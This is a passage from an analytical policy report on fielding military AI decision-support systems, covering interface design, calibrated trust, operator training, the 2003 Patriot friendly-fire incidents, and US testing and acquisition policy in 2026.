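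Some information helps operators more if they get it before they have to make a decision. Konaev and colleagues give the example of a soldier in a partly unmanned convoy who needs to know what the trucks will do if they meet an obstacle. They suggest that the system answer such what-if questions in the operator's own language. The soldier could then ask the evening before the drive, when there is time to think about the answer.

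When the system is unsure and passes a case to a person, the designer also has to decide whether to show its best guess. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 items where an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Seeing the AI's answers clearly helped people on the items it got right, but on the others they adopted its wrong answer more often than not. Hiding the guess until the analyst has recorded her own view would protect her independence, but she would lose some correct hints and a few seconds per case. That tradeoff is probably worthwhile for a weapon, where wrong action is the more serious mistake, but probably not for a first search through satellite images.

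When analysts can't check every warning, a system that warns too often can lead them to miss more errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong. A sensitive setting flags 400 labels, including 80 of the wrong ones, and a stricter setting flags 100, including 50 of the wrong ones. If analysts can check only 150 labels and pick at random among those flagged, they will find 30 errors with the sensitive setting and all 50 that the strict one flags. They will find more errors with the sensitive setting only if they can check more than 250 labels. False warnings can also make people less likely to respond. In laboratory work on alarms in the 1990s, James Bliss and colleagues found that most people responded to an alarm about as often as it was genuine, so a warning that is right one time in five may get a response one time in five. The setting should therefore depend on how many checks a unit can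 make in a busy hour, which the programme office can measure.

The last trade-off is between an accurate model that nobody can explain and a simpler one that people can follow. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* argues on legal grounds for giving explainability more weight, and considers how the law of war applies to systems whose workings even their designers don't understand. An explainable model also makes it easier to find the cause of a mistake afterwards. Whether it leads to better decisions depends on how many more errors it helps people catch.

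| | Opaque model | Explainable model |
|---|---|---|
| Right without a person | 95% | 92% |
| Wrong outputs that people override | 20% | 60% |
| Right outputs that people override | 1% | 2% |
| Right with a person | 95% | 95% |

With these invented figures, the explainable model overcomes its three-point deficit only because people catch 60 per cent of its errors, compared with 20 per cent of the opaque model's. If they caught only 20 per cent of its errors, the result would be 92 per cent. None of the civilian experiments above shows an increase in the share of errors caught as large as that from 20 to 60 per cent. For tables of figures, such as maintenance records, a simple model is often about as accurate as an opaque one, and the programme office should choose it. For images, a simple model is seldom nearly as accurate.

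A programme office can settle most of these choices for its own system by experiment. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) offers a workable design from emergency medicine. It compared displays with no AI support, with information only, and with information plus recommendations. It deliberately made three of every 12 recommendations wrong, enough to measure over-reliance without teaching people to distrust everything. An army could run the same comparison with its own officers and screens, allowing 72 seconds per case, and choose the display that leads to the least harmful mistakes.

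## Training commanders and checking that their trust is justified

A screen can warn a commander that the haze is thicker than in any test, but she still has to know how to respond. Training before the system is fielded needs to teach her its operating envelope, the ways it typically fails, how to check an output, when to override one, and how to do the job without the system.

### What to teach, and to whom

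A general course on AI covers only a little of this. An officer can learn from it that a recogniser can fail on images unlike its training data, but she has to practise on her own brigade's system to learn that it mistakes combine harvesters for launchers, or that the thermal camera is a good check at night and a poor one at noon. The general course is still worth having because its lessons apply to later systems too. Engineers may replace the recogniser twice a year, but the new one can also give wrong answers with high confidence.

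Commanders and operators need different versions of the five lessons.

| | Commander | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | Which missions, places and enemy tricks fall outside the tests | How to tell from the screen that the system has left its envelope |
| Typical failures | Which would do most harm on this mission, and how often to expect them | What each one looks like |
| Checking | How long a check takes, and what she gives up by waiting | How to do it, with a second drone or a thermal image |
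| Overriding | What threshold to set, and who may act without asking her | When to reject a label and when to pass it up |
| Working without it | When to switch it off, and how much slower the unit will be | How to do the task by hand |

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) suggests that commanders ask how well defined a decision-support system's scope is, whether its training data supports its conclusions, and what the people and the machine can do together. For example, a program that estimates public mood from social media posts in one dialect of Arabic may be wrong about a country where people speak another.

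They also want users to understand that some uncertainty can't be reduced. Thousands of tosses can establish that a coin is fair, but they don't help predict the next toss. Even with physical laws and good instruments, forecasters can reliably predict the weather only about a week ahead. An officer who has learned this will be suspicious of any tool that gives her attack a 94 per cent chance of success.

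Practice without the system is easy to drop from a crowded timetable. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the crash of Air France Flight 447 in the Atlantic in 2009. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the crew stalled the aircraft, which the automation normally prevents. The number of alerts made it hard to see what was happening, and because automation had made such emergencies rare, pilots had few chances to practise for them. An analyst who has relied on a recogniser for a year could be similarly unprepared when the enemy jams the data link. A unit can guard against this by switching the system off on, say, one exercise day in ten, and scoring that day like the others.

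### Forty outputs without a failure

Suppose each trainee in a class of 30 sees 40 outputs from a system that is right 99.5 per cent of the time. Forty outputs are too few to show any of them the true error rate of 1 in 200. Each trainee has an 82 per cent chance (0.995⁴⁰) of seeing no errors, so about 25 will finish without seeing one. Most of the others will see one error in 40 outputs, which is five times the true rate.

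Longer practice is a slow remedy, so instructors have to plant failures among the outputs. Without planted failures, a trainee needs 598 outputs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, which takes 12 hours at 72 seconds per output. If the failure she most needs to see involves a launcher under a canvas cover, and such failures make up a tenth of the total, she needs about 6,000 outputs and 120 hours for the same chance of seeing one.

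There is some evidence that this works. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues gave 24 people an automated aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated process plant. Those whose training had included failures of the aid checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail. They still didn't check everything they should have. In a review cited in the West Point study by Kahn and colleagues, people made more errors of automation bias with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

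The failures used in training have to be realistic. If an instructor swaps labels at random, some errors will be obvious, such as a tractor labelled as a launcher in bright sunshine, and trainees will conclude that errors are easy to spot. Real failures are better training material, if records of them exist. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Konaev and colleagues' study of trust, advises commanders to document AI flaws and user mistakes much as units already report other mishaps. It proposes that a "responsible AI officer" in each unit do this.

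### When planted failures teach the wrong lesson

If 10 of the 40 practice outputs are wrong, the system looks 75 per cent reliable. A trainee might learn to override 60 per cent of wrong outputs and 10 per cent of right ones, then take those habits to a system that is right 99.5 per cent of the time.

| Of 10,000 outputs | In training | In the field |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 2,500 | 50 |
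| Wrong outputs she corrects | 1,500 | 30 |
| Right outputs she overrides | 750 | 995 |
| Right decisions with her | 8,250 | 8,985 |
| Right decisions without her | 7,500 | 9,950 |

In training she adds 750 right decisions and earns a good mark, but in the field the same habits lead to 965 fewer right decisions. Under the first section's rule for accepting and overriding, her ratio of 6 is above the threshold of 3 in training but far below the threshold of 199 in the field. Her caution in the field would be justified only if acting on a wrong label were more than 33 times as bad as overriding a right one.

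But the trainee may not keep those habits. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only one picture in 100 did, they missed 30 per cent. After a month of faultless labels, the trainee will probably catch fewer than 60 per cent of the errors. Planted failures could therefore make her too suspicious in the first week and still not keep her alert in the tenth.

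Instructors can reduce both problems. They should tell trainees that they planted the failures, and how often the system really fails. They can use one exercise with many failures to teach trainees to recognize them, then run a long exercise with a failure rate close to the real one. If the system really does fail in haze, planting most of the failures there will teach trainees to doubt labels in haze instead of all labels. Instructors should also deduct marks for every good output a trainee rejects.

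Airport security services deal with fading alertness by adding fake weapons to the X-ray images that screeners check during real screening, and telling them afterwards. An army could do the same in a first search through satellite images, but it would be reckless to do so in a live feed that leads to a strike.

### What happened with Patriot in 2003

The best-documented case of crews trusting a military system too much involves Patriot, a US Army air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. In 2003 its software used no machine learning and classified each tracked object by written rules, based on features such as speed and flight path. In semi-automatic mode, it ranked the threats and a person ordered each shot. In automatic mode, it fired unless a person stopped it.

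About 60 American and allied Patriot units took part in the invasion of Iraq, mainly to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Patriot engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success. But there were also three friendly-fire incidents:

- On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, and both crew members died. The software had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars.
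- Soon afterwards an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot took for an enemy missile site. Nobody died.
- On 2 April Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the software had classified as a ballistic missile, and killed the pilot.

The British inquiry into the Tornado, which reported in 2004, found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's identification transponder, which had probably failed, and received no reply. They believed they were under attack and fired. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The inquiry considered them fully trained, but the Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but not identifying false alarms.

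An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that the officers who control Patriot's fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of all aircraft had atrophied. In their study of automation bias, Kahn and colleagues write that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and that critics called the training "rote drills". Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged trust in the system.

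That training suited a sky full of missiles. In the first 30 days of the war, Patriot met nine missiles and some 41,000 sorties by friendly aircraft. Two ways of stating its record give very different impressions. It shot down fewer than one friendly sortie in 20,000, which sounds like a system to trust without question. But two of its 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, the 18 per cent that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported when the Army asked it to review human performance in the incidents. A crew about to fire needs the second figure, because the crew's decision begins when the system has already declared a target hostile. (It is the share of alerts that are right, from the section on requirements, in another form.)

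The Defense Science Board blamed three problems besides training. The identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems shared so little information that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The operating rules, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks, not this war. The board wanted operators to have more control, which it said would require changes to software and displays as well as training.

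Telling people to take control was not enough. Breaking Defense notes that the F/A-18 was shot down after the Army had introduced safety measures meant to put humans firmly in charge. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), crews were keeping their launchers on standby so that the system couldn't fire by itself. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to ready, apparently to be prepared. He knew he was in charge, but he misunderstood what his order would do. The system was still in automatic mode, and it fired.

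### The Army's habits and the Navy's

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. It has similar modes and can also fire without a person's order, but the Navy trained its crews to lean the other way. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying each radar track, and can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A training manual from 1991 warned them that the identification equipment might be faulty and told them to send as many aircraft as possible to look at a doubtful contact. (If there was no time, they had to assume that it was an enemy, so even the Navy's sceptical training had a dangerous default.)

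The comparison shows that two services can give people very different roles with much the same machine, but a handful of accidents in different wars can't show which practice is safer. The Vincennes was an Aegis ship, and its one error killed far more people than Patriot's errors did in 2003. Patriot's automatic default also made sense, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide.

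A crew should probably learn both habits and when to switch between them. An exercise could begin with ten incoming missiles and continue with several hours of friendly aircraft, one of them with a dead transponder.

### Whether knowing about AI helps

One might expect people who know more about AI to rely on it more sensibly. The largest experiment on this question found a less convenient pattern. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Each person did ten rounds of the aircraft task that the West Point cadets in the previous section did later, with 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn also measured people's background in AI: whether they had heard about it, could answer questions about it and had used or programmed it. These are the estimated chances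 of changing an answer after advice from the AI:

| Measure of background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a little background in AI deferred to it most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own understanding. If training changes people's deference in the same way, a short course could take them from mild suspicion to the greatest deference and leave them there.

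That is a reason to worry about short courses, but it is far from proof that they do harm. Horowitz and Kahn didn't train anyone, and people who choose to learn about AI may differ in other ways. Only 25 of the 9,000 people got both knowledge questions right, so few were near the top of the scale. Half of the advice was correct, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily automation bias. Better evidence comes from people who had done badly in the practice rounds. When they changed their answers, about 50 per cent of the changes were right among those with the least background, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most.

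Kahn and colleagues estimated that the 236 West Point cadets adopted the AI's answer 8 per cent of the time when it was wrong and the picture was clear enough to check, compared with 18 per cent for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The difference is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military education was the cause. The cadets were more likely to be men and to study science, and they took part in 2025, whereas the public took part in 2022. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in practice against the public's 52 per cent, although the estimate allows for that. Once the researchers accounted for whether people were cadets or members of the public, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice.

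They also reported that the two groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 44 and 45 per cent of trials. These figures are hard to interpret. The study describes the trials as those in which the AI contradicted the person. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, 44 per cent of them with AI advice, makes about 519 trials, and the study counted 516, so the count seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, many of the people who "rejected" right advice already had the right answer and kept it.

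Much of what is known about officers concerns what they say, which is weaker evidence than what they do.

| People studied | What researchers recorded | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 adults in nine countries | Whether they changed an answer after advice | Behaviour |
| 236 cadets and 702 young adults | The same, and their opinions of AI | Behaviour and attitudes |
| Officers at two US war colleges | Their trust in systems described to them | Attitudes |
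| 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Willingness to approve an imagined strike | Stated intention |
| 200 civilians judging coloured dots | Whether they learned when to believe the AI | Behaviour, with feedback |

People's attitudes to AI don't always match how they use it. The cadets were more excited about AI than the public, more worried about its dangers, and less inclined to think it more accurate than people, but nobody could have predicted from those answers how often they would follow a wrong recommendation. Only the dot experiment gave people enough feedback to learn how the AI they were using erred, and most did so within 50 trials. That supports practice on the particular system over general lessons, at least when someone can tell the trainee the right answer each time.

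### Measuring calibrated trust before release

The cheapest way to measure trust is a questionnaire. A common type asks people how far they agree, on a seven-point scale, with statements such as "the system is dependable". An average of 5.8 shows that a crew trusts the system, but not whether that trust is justified. It is better to ask "Of 100 labels like this one, how many would be right?" separately for clear air, haze and dusk, because testers can compare the answers with the system's real record. An officer who says 90 for haze when the true figure is 77 trusts the system too much in haze.

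Testers also need to watch what people accept. Suppose three crews each judge 200 labels, of which 150 are right.

| | Trust score (of 7) | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Right decisions (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew A | 5.8 | 96% | 80% | 154 |
| Crew B | 5.8 | 92% | 30% | 173 |
| Crew C | 3.1 | 60% | 20% | 130 |

The questionnaire does not distinguish crew A from crew B, although B catches 35 wrong labels and A catches 10. Crew C catches the most errors but makes the worst decisions. It is right less often than the recogniser alone, which would have been right 150 times. A programme office that looks only at errors caught would choose crew C as its model.

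These measurements need a lot of wrong outputs. With only 50, crew B's 30 per cent could reflect a true rate anywhere between 17 and 43 per cent. Measuring it to within five points takes about 320 wrong outputs, and a system that is right 99.5 per cent of the time would have to produce about 64,000 outputs to yield that many. So testers have to plant failures too, and the rate they measure will probably make the crew look better than it is, because people notice frequent errors better than rare ones. A long session with only two or three planted failures is worth adding, because the combined results from many crews give a rough idea of how much alertness fades.

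The third method compares people alone, AI alone and both together, as the Defense Innovation Unit wants its evaluation system to do. Officers should see different cases in each part, so that they can't remember the answers, and half should start with the AI and half without it. Testers need about 900 decisions in each part to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 80 to 85 per cent right, or more if a few officers make most of the decisions. After several weeks of practice with the AI, it is useful to add a fourth part in which the same officers work without it again. If they do worse than at the start, the system is eroding skills they will need when it fails.

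The Pentagon's AI office has published a framework for testing human-systems integration, the fit between a system and the people who use it. The framework includes usability, workload and trust in the test plan, along with how well people and machine perform together. This helps mainly because these measures are scheduled early, while there is still time to change the screen design. In 2023 the Pentagon and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation to develop methods for testing whether operators' trust matches what a system can do. The center has since published a guidebook on developing and testing autonomous weapons that merit trust. Neither the office nor the center appears to have published figures showing how closely users' trust in any fielded system matches its reliability.

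Once a unit has such measurements, it can use them to set a qualification. CSET recommends examinations for operators who take part in lethal operations, and regular certification for whole units. To qualify on the brigade's recogniser, an operator might have to accept 95 per cent of correct labels and catch 60 per cent of planted errors at the pace of real work. CSET also advises commanders to set the time, place and context in which their people may use the system. An examiner could test that skill by giving a commander a mission that begins inside the envelope and drifts out of it, and seeing when she notices.

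### What armed forces are doing now

In April 2026 the US Air Force approved a plan to give everyone in the service basic AI literacy, according to Military Times' *Air Force releases plan to recruit, retain AI professionals* (2026). People in AI jobs will have to prove their skills; completing a course will no longer be enough. The skills requirement is the more promising change, and it would be sensible to extend it to the commanders who act on AI outputs. In the document, the Air Force promised an implementation plan but gave no date.

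Military Times' *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (2026) reported in May that a team of about 100 people was preparing to roll out the baseline training. The Navy's senior enlisted sailor said at the same event that about 500 sailors had taken an AI orientation class. He called it a success and said that "with a little bit of training, almost anybody can use" language models. He is right about using them, but that doesn't show the sailors can tell a good answer from a bad one, and on Horowitz and Kahn's curve, people with a little background in AI defer to it most.

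So far the services have mainly reported attendance. In August a RAND report recommended short certificates in AI, data and cyber operations that officers could build up over a career, with training delivered when they need it. But according to Military Times' *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (2026), RAND found a lack of assessments of such certificates in military or government organisations, and wanted pilot programmes and measures of outcomes before any expansion. The pilots could use the measurements above, testing officers on right and wrong outputs before the course, straight after it and six months later, and comparing them with officers still waiting for a place.

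For particular systems, officials put more hope in simulators. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, thinks simulations and exercises will be key to increasing trust between operators and the service's new uncrewed combat aircraft. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) says that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. Comfort is a risky goal, because a simulator in which the uncrewed aircraft always works as intended will increase trust just as much if the real aircraft is unreliable.

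### Whether training can make up for a poor system

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that training operators can't make up for flaws in a system's design. It calls brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to attack "upstream design problems, not operator problems", and argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely set by the time a system is fielded. Managers whose programme is late and over budget will still be tempted to respond to a bad test result by promising to train the users.

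That is mostly right, but it depends on what the user can see.

| What a wrong output leaves for the user to notice | Example | What training can do |
|---|---|---|
| A sign in the evidence | The thermal image shows no launch tubes | Teach her to look for it |
| Only a sign in the conditions | Haze thicker than in the tests | Teach her to check more often in haze |
| Nothing | A disguise that nobody has met before | Nothing, until someone discovers it |

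In the last row, the commander can do no better than the one in the first section who overrode labels at random. If the system is right 80 per cent of the time and she overrides a quarter of its outputs, she will be right 65 per cent of the time, and overriding more of them out of caution will lower that figure further.

Training can help a good deal when officers are able to notice signs that an output is wrong. Suppose a system is right 80 per cent of the time, and the officers using it override 5 per cent of its right outputs and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. Their decisions are then right 82 per cent of the time. If a course doubles the share of errors they catch, that rises to 88 per cent. Engineers might need months to achieve the same gain by improving the recogniser. But the course works only if officers have time to look, and they forget what they learned or move to new posts, whereas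 a software improvement stays in every copy.

Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that flaws in buying and developing software explain military accidents that people often blame on crews or organisations. One of his cases is an earlier Patriot disaster, in February 1991, when a battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. A small timing error in the software grew the longer the computer ran, and after about 100 hours the radar was looking for the missile in the wrong place. Specialists knew of the flaw and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they doubted any crew would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

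Restarting would have fixed the problem, so in a sense better instruction could have saved those soldiers. According to congressional investigators, the Army had warned users about "very long run times" a few days earlier but hadn't specified a number of hours. An instruction to restart every eight hours would have been useful, but someone in the software office had to know the limit before anyone could teach it. In that respect, training depends on testing.

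While an opaque system stays the same, people can learn when it errs without knowing why, as most of the people judging dots did. Opacity is a bigger obstacle when the system changes. Kahn and colleagues describe how Boeing added software to the 737 MAX to help keep it stable but did not explain the change well to pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Pilots on those flights, and on a third that narrowly avoided a crash, did not respond as Boeing had assumed they would.

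The same could happen whenever the Pentagon replaces a language model. An officer who has spent weeks learning how one model fails may find that its replacement fails in other ways. For a tool that summarises reports, a page of notes and a few examples of the new model's failures may be enough. For a system that proposes targets, the programme office should run new tests to find where the new version fails, and crews should practise on those failures before they use it.

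## Deciding whether the system is ready to field

By this stage testers have measured the brigade's recogniser and crews have practised on its failures. It still misses some launchers and mistakes some trucks for them. Somebody has to decide whether it is good enough to use, and analysts must search the video without it for each extra month of testing.

### Who decides, and what they need to see

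In the American system several people share the decision. An acquisition official approves the purchase and release, operational testers report what crews managed to do with the system, and a commander later decides whether to use it on a mission. The Pentagon's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, sets out who may accept the risk from a known hazard. It grades the risk by how bad the result could be and how likely it is. A programme manager may accept a low or medium risk, the executive who oversees several programmes may accept a serious one, and the service's head of acquisition may accept a high one. A representative of the users also has to agree to serious and high risks.

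This grading needs failure rates that testers of AI often can't supply. For a failure that could kill, the standard's suggested boundary between "serious" and "high" is a chance of about one in 1,000 over the life of an item. A recogniser that gets through 299 trials without a failure has shown only that it probably fails less than once in 100 uses, and it may label thousands of vehicles in its life. On that evidence the risk belongs with the head of acquisition. (The standard recognises the difficulty and grades software partly by how much control it has.)

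American law gives independent testers a firm role only in the largest programmes. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve operational test plans for these programmes, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Cost mainly determines which programmes count as large, so cheap software that ranks targets might not qualify even if it could do more harm than an expensive radar.

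Whoever signs needs something short enough to read and specific enough to argue with. For the recogniser it might run like this:

> In daylight over this region's farmland, in clear air or light haze, the recogniser found 370 of 400 launchers and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of other vehicles. We ran 12 trials in thicker haze and make no claim about how well it works there. The red team defeated it within two days by tying branches to the launch tubes. Crews caught 55 per cent of the errors we planted. Analysts working without the recogniser find 60 per cent of launchers.

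The official should also see those percentages as numbers of vehicles. Suppose the recogniser scans 20,000 vehicles a month, 400 of them launchers. It will wrongly flag 784 of the other 19,600. If analysts reject 95 per cent of those and a second drone clears 90 per cent of the rest, about four harmless vehicles a month will still be reported to the commander as launchers. The number will be higher if the same vehicles fool the recogniser, the analysts and the second drone. An official who would approve "4 per cent" without much thought might hesitate over four vehicles a month and ask what the commander does with such a report.

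### Between yes and no

The official deciding whether to field the system can release it with limits instead of releasing it to everyone or sending it back. She can limit which units get it, where they use it or what they do with its output, and relax those limits as evidence comes in.

| Stage | Who sees the output | What they may do with it | What has to happen before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
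| Shadow use | Testers only | Nothing; analysts work as before | Error rates match the test report |
| Limited release | Two trained teams | Search video, with an analyst checking every alert | The teams find more launchers per hour than before |
| Wider release | The whole brigade | The same | Two months pass without a new kind of failure |
| Wider task | The whole brigade | Let the system send a second drone by itself | Testers have tested that task |

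Shadow use is cheap and underrated. The system runs on live video from the theatre, but nobody acts on its output, so its mistakes hurt no one. Shadow use can't show how people will respond to the output, so the teams in the next stage matter, and they should be as ordinary as the crews in an operational trial.

Each stage also needs a rule for going back, written before anyone has a reason to explain bad results away. If testers found that one label in ten was wrong, a brigade might check 100 labels in the first week and suspend the system if 17 or more are wrong. The brigade would then have about a 2 per cent chance of suspending the system if the error rate were still one in ten, and about a 98 per cent chance if it had risen to one in four.

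That rule works for false alarms, because an analyst looks at every alert. Missed launchers are much harder to notice in use, and the brigade may not learn of one until it fires. In the quiet province from the section on requirements, the detector leaves 933 of 1,000 objects unflagged, and two of them are targets. An analyst would have to go through about 470 unflagged objects to find one target.

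Withdrawing a system is often the hardest option, because by then people have built their work around it. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. The order followed a dispute over the limits Anthropic placed on military use of the models, not over their reliability. The day after the order, American forces went to war with Iran, reportedly still using Claude. If an error had turned up that week, commanders would have had to choose between a faulty tool and a targeting process that fewer people remembered how to run by hand. An official who approves a release should know how long it would take to reverse and who would do the work in the meantime.

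### What waiting costs

Delay can also kill people. In 2007 roadside bombs in Iraq were killing American soldiers in lightly protected vehicles, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates made heavier, mine-resistant trucks the Pentagon's highest-priority purchase. The Pentagon bought them from several makers while testing was still going on, and they saved many lives. They later did badly on Afghanistan's narrow tracks, and the Pentagon had to buy a lighter version. Buying them before testing was finished was still the right decision. But the trucks used proven technology, engineers understood how a V-shaped hull deflects a blast, and drivers could see when a road was too narrow. Operators get much less warning when a learned component leaves its operating envelope.

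A rough calculation can compare fielding a system now with testing it first. Suppose enemy drones kill four soldiers a month across a force, and a new gun with AI aiming would prevent three of those deaths if it worked properly. Suppose also that there is a 30 per cent chance the gun has a hidden fault that would make it fire on friendly aircraft and kill five more people a month than it saves. Three months of tests would show whether the gun has the fault. Without tests, crews would recognise the fault after four months of use.

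| Decision | Deaths from waiting, if the gun is sound | Deaths from the fault, if there is one | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for three months, then field | 9 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Field everywhere and stop testing | 0 | 20 | 6.0 |
| Field everywhere and go on testing | 0 | 15 | 4.5 |
| Field to the tenth of units under heaviest attack, and go on testing | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

The last row assumes that those units suffer half the drone attacks but account for only a tenth of the danger to friendly aircraft. If an ordinary tenth of the force got the gun instead, the figure would be 6.1, hardly better than waiting. So a limited release is most valuable where the need is great and the possible harm is small. Programme offices are often tempted to start with a quiet unit near headquarters instead.

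Whether fielding everywhere is better than testing first depends heavily on how soon somebody notices the fault. If crews recognise it after one month, fielding without further tests leads to 1.5 expected deaths, fewer than in any other row. If they take eight months, the figure is 12. Advocates of speed therefore need good monitoring even more than advocates of testing do.

The table also gives every death the same weight. If the fault kills civilians, who never agreed to take part in the experiment, a government may reasonably give their deaths more weight. Doubling that weight makes testing first better than either way of fielding everywhere, but the limited release is still the best option. All these numbers are invented. A programme office would find the 30 per cent hardest to defend, and a contractor will put it lower.

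Independent testers exist largely because officials once underestimated such risks. In the early 1980s the US Army was buying Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun whose computer was supposed to pick out and rank approaching aircraft. Congress set up the independent test office in 1983, partly because it doubted that the services tested their own weapons rigorously enough. Operational tests then showed that the gun was little better than existing weapons, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it in August 1985, after the Pentagon had spent about $1.8 billion. The tests would have been far more useful before the Army ordered dozens of guns.

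Fielding a bad system also makes users less willing to trust the systems that follow. Konaev and colleagues reported that users rate a system lower than it deserves after an early error. A brigade that has shot at its own helicopter will be slow to accept the next AI-guided gun, however good it is. Nobody can quantify this loss of trust, so people tend to leave it out when they debate whether to field a system.

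### Whether rivals will wait

The remaining argument for speed is that China won't hold back. In January Hegseth called military AI a race, and argued that going too slowly would endanger American security more than "imperfect alignment" would, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report. (By "alignment" people in the field mean how well an AI does what its makers and users intend.)

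Chinese specialists are less confident when they write for one another. In 2024 Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare, many of them by officers and researchers at military institutions. The specialists' concerns closely resembled American ones. They worried that China's armed forces lacked good combat data, dependable sensors and networks, and adequate ways of testing AI. Some doubted that commanders could trust systems whose reasoning nobody could explain.

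This evidence is limited because officers who want a bigger research budget have a reason to describe problems, the articles all predate today's leading models, and a commander who doubts a weapon may still be ordered to use it. But the articles do weaken the claim that a rival is about to field dependable AI while Washington works on test plans. If both sides are unsure which of their systems work, the side that finds out first gains an advantage, and testing is one way to find out. Rivalry is a stronger reason to quickly field defences against swarms of drones or missiles, which people are too slow to stop whatever China does, than to quickly field software that writes staff reports.

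### American policy since January 2026

The Department of War's current AI strategy, adopted in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, directs the department to give users the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It also sets up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that when Hegseth introduced the strategy, he listed test and evaluation among the barriers that the department would now treat as "operational risks".

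A board like this can usefully remove requirements that are duplicates, or that were made for aircraft and are pointless for software, which a programme manager alone can seldom do. But whether a rule is statutory is a poor guide to whether it protects people. Congress has required operational testing of major programmes, so the board can't waive that. Directive 3000.09, with its senior reviews of autonomous weapons, is the Pentagon's own policy, as are most of its rules for testing AI, so on a plain reading the board could waive them. The board doesn't appear to have published a list of its waivers. Listing the rule, the system and the person who accepted the risk would take very little time.

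The 30-day rule is workable for some tasks, provided the tests are ready before the model arrives. The comparison of people alone, AI alone and the two together, described in the previous section, needs about 1,800 decisions from officers. At 72 seconds each, that is 36 hours of work, or less than two hours each for 20 officers. A month is enough to learn whether a new model is better at summarising reports or checking identifications, but too short to compare campaign plans, because that would take nearly 400 war games per staff.

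The pace could still overwhelm the testers. If four companies each release a new model every two months, one will arrive about every 15 days, and two test campaigns will always be running at once. A programme office can reduce the load by making each new model available for low-risk work within 30 days, while targeting cells keep the old version until testers have repeated the targeting tests on the new one. A rule that users must have access to the newest model doesn't have to require every system to run on it.

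President Trump widened the policy in June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced President Biden's memorandum on AI in national security and covers the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces. Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. CADE Project's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies* gives more weight to the oversight that the memorandum keeps, including for reliability. Both readings are compatible with the memorandum, which orders agencies to remove barriers to deployment and to assure what they deploy, but leaves them to decide what to do when a test takes longer than the schedule allows. The revised Directive 3000.09, which the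 memorandum also ordered and which was due in September, could settle that question.

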